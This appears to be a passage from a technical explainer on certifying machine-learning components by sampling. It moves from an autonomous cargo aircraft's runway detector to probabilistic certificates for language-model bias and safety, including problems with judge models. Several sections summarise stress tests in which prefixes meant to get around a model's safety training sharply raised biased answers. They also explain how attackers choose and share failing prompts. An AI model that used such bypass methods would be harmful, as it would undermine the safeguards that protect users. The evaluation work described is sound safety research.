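How much an update matters depends on which part of the system the safe region describes. A simplex monitor uses the fallback controller's region, which remains valid when engineers retrain the main controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* lists testing new controllers and updating them during operation among the design's original purposes. Worn brakes or a heavier load would still invalidate the region, because they change how the fallback performs. Similarly, the boundary that MLCSHE finds remains valid if the detector is replaced, but not if the planner is. A forecasting network trained on the old component's outputs may need retraining, whereas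 the Taylor monitor has nothing to retrain.

### The runway detector after 2023

In 2023, Moss and colleagues wrote that their method was being used to "supplement the FAA certification process" for the machine learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States. Two of the four authors worked at Xwing, which was converting a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo plane, to fly itself.

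The timing fits the start of a certification project. In April 2023, Axios' *One startup is a big step closer to pilotless commercial cargo flights* reported that Xwing had submitted its certification plan to the FAA. This document opens the process and sets out how a company intends to show that its aircraft is safe. According to Flying's *Joby Acquires Autonomous Flight Developer Xwing*, the FAA then gave the company's Superpilot system an official project designation, the first for a large uncrewed aircraft in the standard category. The designation gives the project a formal place in the FAA's work, but neither step is an approval.

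By the time Joby Aviation, a maker of electric air taxis, bought Xwing, the Caravan had made more than 250 autonomous flights and 500 automatic landings. Even if all 500 landings had been flawless and independent, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate per landing is below about 0.6 percent. The similar figure that Moss and colleagues estimated for the detector, 0.58 percent, is not comparable because it is the chance that the network misses the runway in one simulated image, and an aircraft can land safely after missing it in a few images.

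Flying's *Xwing Awarded Military Airworthiness for Autonomous Cessna Caravan* reports that the aircraft has since received a Military Flight Release from AFWERX, the innovation arm of the US Air Force, allowing it to carry cargo in unrestricted airspace. The release doesn't permit commercial service. Clouse (2025), in *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*, reports that an autonomous Caravan also took part in an Air Force exercise across the Pacific in July 2025.

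In September 2026 a Cessna Caravan with Joby's system crossed the United States. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) reports that the aircraft covered 3,199 miles and taxied, took off, flew and landed without any control input from the safety pilot on board. People supervised it remotely from as far as 2,323 miles away. The company describes the approach as adding an autonomous system to "an already-certified airframe", but the airframe's certificate doesn't by itself cover the software that flies it.

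These demonstrations are impressive, and the crossing exposed the aircraft to unfamiliar airports and real thunderstorms. But none is a civil certificate for the autonomous system, and none shows how much weight the FAA gave to the failure estimate. The researchers' word for how their method was used is "supplement", which suggests that the estimate accompanied other evidence and didn't replace it.

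### Writing a region into an operating limit

A learned region can support certification most directly by helping set the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For a self-driving car, these might include road types, speeds, weather and time of day. For the runway detector, a tester could propose limits such as glide angles from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees and distances up to 3 nautical miles.

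Such a statement has to include more than the sampled parameters. If every simulated approach was to the same airport in clear daylight, the airport, the weather and the daylight are limits too. The statement also has to name the software version and the specification.

The crew or a monitor should be able to check each limit in flight. For example, they can check "visibility above 5 kilometers" if an instrument measures visibility, but they can't check "images similar to the training data" until someone defines how to measure similarity.

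Whether sampled evidence can justify a limit depends on how rare failures must be. A purity of 99.5 percent may be enough for a component whose mistakes the rest of the system catches. If a specification allowed one failure in a billion landings, Wilks's formula would require 6.9 billion safe runs for 99.9 percent confidence, or about 13,000 years of simulation at a minute per run. Sampling can then still show where a network is worth using, but the safety case needs something more, such as a fallback with its own proof or a second sensor that fails independently.

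## Language models and regions of prompts

Most people use a language model through a chat window or a programming interface, which takes a prompt and returns an answer. This black-box access is enough for random sampling, but there is no natural region of prompts to sample from. A glide angle of 3 degrees lies between 2.9 and 3.1, but prompts have no such order. Changing one word in a prompt can reverse its meaning, and the same question can be written in entirely different words.

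Volume is no more useful than distance for measuring a region of prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about $10^{10000}$ possible prompts for a model that reads up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a uniform sample would reveal little about the prompts that people write.

The same prompt can also get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next, because models usually pick each token at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens appear. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to a single prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Anyone who claims that a prompt is safe therefore has to state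 the settings as well as the model.

### Three substitutes for a region

A tester can define a region as all the prompts that a template generates. One medical template is a question about which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for patients with another, and a program fills in the names from a database. The blanks work like scenario parameters, so the region is readable and easy to sample. But it leaves out other wordings of the same question. It also gives a rare disease the same weight as a common one unless the tester adjusts the probabilities.

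The region can also be all paraphrases of a question. Paraphrases matter because swapping synonyms alone can make a model's answer wrong, as Wang, Jin and colleagues point out in *CluCERT*. Nobody can list every paraphrase, so in practice the region is whatever a rewriting program produces. That region leaves out phrasings the program would never write, and the tester still needs a rule for deciding when a rewording has changed the meaning.

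The third substitute is a ball around the prompt in embedding space, where distance is well defined. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a model converts a token. Only isolated points in this space correspond to text, so almost no point in the ball matches anything a user could type. A paraphrase in different words may also lie far outside the ball. To use this method, the tester needs to feed embeddings directly into the model, which suppliers of closed models don't allow.

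### A certificate for biased answers

Chaudhary and colleagues' method, LLMCert-B, measures how often a model treats demographic groups differently. It works like this:

1. Take two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a request to complete a sentence about a man in some profession and the same request about a woman.
2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
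3. Run the model on each prompt separately.
4. Give both answers to a bias detector, which returns 0 if it finds no bias and 1 if it does.
5. Repeat with 50 independent prefixes and compute a confidence interval for the share of unbiased pairs.

If $f$ is the model, $D$ the detector and $\Delta$ the distribution of prompt pairs, the unknown quantity is

$$\Pr_{(P_1, P_2) \sim \Delta}\big[D(f(P_1), f(P_2)) = 0\big].$$

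The specification concerns two runs at once, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be biased when compared with the other.

The interval comes from a 1934 method by Clopper and Pearson. For its upper limit, the method takes the formula for a box test that tolerates some failures and solves it for the failure rate instead of the number of runs. With no failures in 50 pairs and 95 percent confidence, the upper limit $\bar p$ follows from Wilks's formula:

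$$(1-\bar p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad \bar p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

A single failure would raise the limit to 9.1 percent, and a limit of 0.5 percent would require 598 pairs without a failure. LLMCert-B reports a two-sided interval and allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, so the best possible result with 50 samples is an unbiased share of 92.9 to 100 percent.

Chaudhary and colleagues first posted the work in May 2024, and their results are now history. They tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 250 sentences about professions and 48 statements of racial stereotypes. Some prefixes were random tokens, and others were variations on known texts meant to get around a model's safety training. A third kind came from a ball in embedding space. The table shows average intervals for five of the models on the profession sentences:

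| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, random prefix | Unbiased, hostile prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

All five models would have scored nearly perfectly on an ordinary benchmark without prefixes. Their scores differed clearly with the hostile prefixes, though the researchers had switched off Gemini's safety filters and counted refusals as unbiased.

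Each interval describes one sentence with random prefixes. With 250 separate certificates at 95 percent confidence, about 12 could be wrong. Someone who kept only the sentences that passed would have to correct for all 250 attempts, as with boxes. After that correction, fifty pairs without a failure would show only that a sentence's failure rate is at most 15.7 percent.

### Later certificates

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended this approach to images, conversations and exact calculations for single prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. In one example, a driving simulator produces random road scenes and a model answers questions about them. With 200 scenes per test, the model Qwen2-VL correctly recognized that a right turn was possible in 78 to 88 percent of scenes in clear weather, but in only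 3 to 10 percent in hard rain. When the question was whether the car had to stop, rain improved the model's answers, and the interval for its accuracy rose from 49–61 percent to 79–90 percent. In both cases, a certificate for clear weather would have been a poor guide to accuracy in rain.

*BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the model's risk for each prompt, then samples 300 prompts per task to estimate what share are risky. If none of the 300 were risky, the share for the whole task would be below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

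For a single prompt, Nazeri and colleagues add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a guaranteed lower bound even when harm is too rare for ordinary sampling to detect. This bound can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

In a conversation, as with a controller running over time, the safety guarantee weakens with each step. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 94.2 percent, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that all ten turns of a conversation are safe is only 55 percent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains a better bound by grouping similar turns in embedding space and treating moves between groups separately. Sampling whole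 conversations also avoids the problem. For example, a program in Lumos can draw random paths through a network of related questions and count each conversation as one run.

### Neighboring prompts

A correct answer to one prompt is weak evidence that a model will answer similar prompts correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. The tasks are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every prompt six times, and the researchers estimated from these runs how often it would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four prompts four times.

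The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers in a family to be right, they averaged 86 percent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 right in only 61 percent of families. The measured figures are higher because errors cluster on particular prompts, some of which a model fails every time.

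The errors cluster much less within families. For the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four prompts, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 runs on that variant, and 11 in 324 runs on the other three combined. A surrogate that predicted each outcome from the neighboring prompts would have classified the difficult variant as safe.

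The 86 percent figure doesn't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. The test also measures correctness rather than safety, and misread images caused about three-quarters of the wrong answers. But the people who wrote the prompts tried to keep the difficulty the same within each family, and human-made variants are the kind of small change that a region of prompts is supposed to include.

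### When the judge is wrong

A simulator can measure whether a car left its lane, but deciding whether an answer is biased or harmful usually takes judgment, which testers often leave to another model. LLMCert-B's detector for the profession sentences agreed with the majority of three people on 76 percent of 490 pairs. It was right 93 percent of the time when it reported bias, but it found only half of the pairs that people considered biased. If it misses the same share in new tests, a limit of 5.8 percent on detected bias means a limit of about 11.6 percent on actual bias.

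Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of error. Applied to safety, let $a$ be the share of answers that the judge accepts, $q_1$ the chance that it accepts a safe answer and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects an unsafe one. The true safe share is

$$\theta = \frac{a + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. If the judge accepts 85 percent of answers, then 91.7 percent are safe, so the judge is too strict overall. If it accepts 60 percent, only half are safe, so it is too lenient.

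People have to label some answers to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, and the number of these labels limits the precision of the result. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 labeled answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of others. Certifying a failure rate below 1 percent this way would require far more labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (James Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can magnify errors in its numerator, because a weak judge makes the denominator small. When one judge graded a model's answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.094, so an error of 1 point in the accepted share would become more than 10 points. The same judge had a denominator of 0.382 for another model's answers, so a correction measured on one model may not suit another.

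Safety judges also vary by subject and by the kind of prompt:

- *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that they recognize violent content better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.
- Three of the judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. For one of them, the ratio reached about twenty to one.
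- On answers to hostile prompts, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did little better than chance. People labeled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged, so this result says more about false alarms than about missed harm.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 pairs of prompts and answers as harmful, another marked 103, and the judge model marked 163. A certificate that at most 0.5 percent of answers are harmful means little without agreement on whose definition of "harmful" applies.

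One remedy is to certify the judge too, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does for models that block malicious inputs. The paper uses Clopper-Pearson limits on the share of malicious examples that a model lets through, and corrects for the number of candidate instructions tried. If a judge of answers caught all of 29 randomly drawn unsafe answers, that would show with 95 percent confidence that it misses at most 10 percent. If it also flagged none of 50 answers from the tested model, the true failure rate would be at most 6.5 percent, with 90 percent confidence in both results together. The 29 answers have to resemble the unsafe answers that the tested model would give, which are hard to collect if it rarely gives any.

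Some tests don't need a judge of this kind. In the driving example, the simulator's data show whether a barrier blocks the road, so a program only has to compare the model's answer with the right one.

### People who choose their prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues state that LLMCert-B describes a model's average behavior, not its worst case. Someone who wants a harmful answer doesn't draw prompts from the certified distribution. If that distribution contains a million equally likely prompts and a person uses only one, they use that prompt a million times as often as random sampling would select it. Multiplying a limit of 5.8 percent by a million gives a limit far above 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

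Rare failures can also become common without much effort by any one person. If one prompt in 10,000 fails and a service answers a million prompts a day, about 100 fail each day. Anyone who notices a failing prompt can share it, and if many people then use it, the old sample no longer represents what people ask.

*BEAVER* includes hostile prompts in the distribution by pairing each request with 100 to 200 contexts meant to make the model comply. This makes the average more relevant, but it still covers only attacks that someone already knew about. With so few contexts, a tester could also run all of them and report the worst result for each request.

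Wang and colleagues instead try to certify that a model's answer withstands rewordings chosen by an adversary. Such a certificate is closer to what someone facing attackers needs, since it doesn't depend on how often each rewording occurs. But an adversary can also write prompts that aren't rewordings of the original.

A third option is to restrict what people can enter. A medical service could offer menus for the drug and the disease and build the prompt itself, so every prompt would come from the tested template. Users could still pick the worst combination, but if there were only a few thousand combinations, the tester could try them all beforehand. A service that accepts free text can't keep prompts within its region this way.
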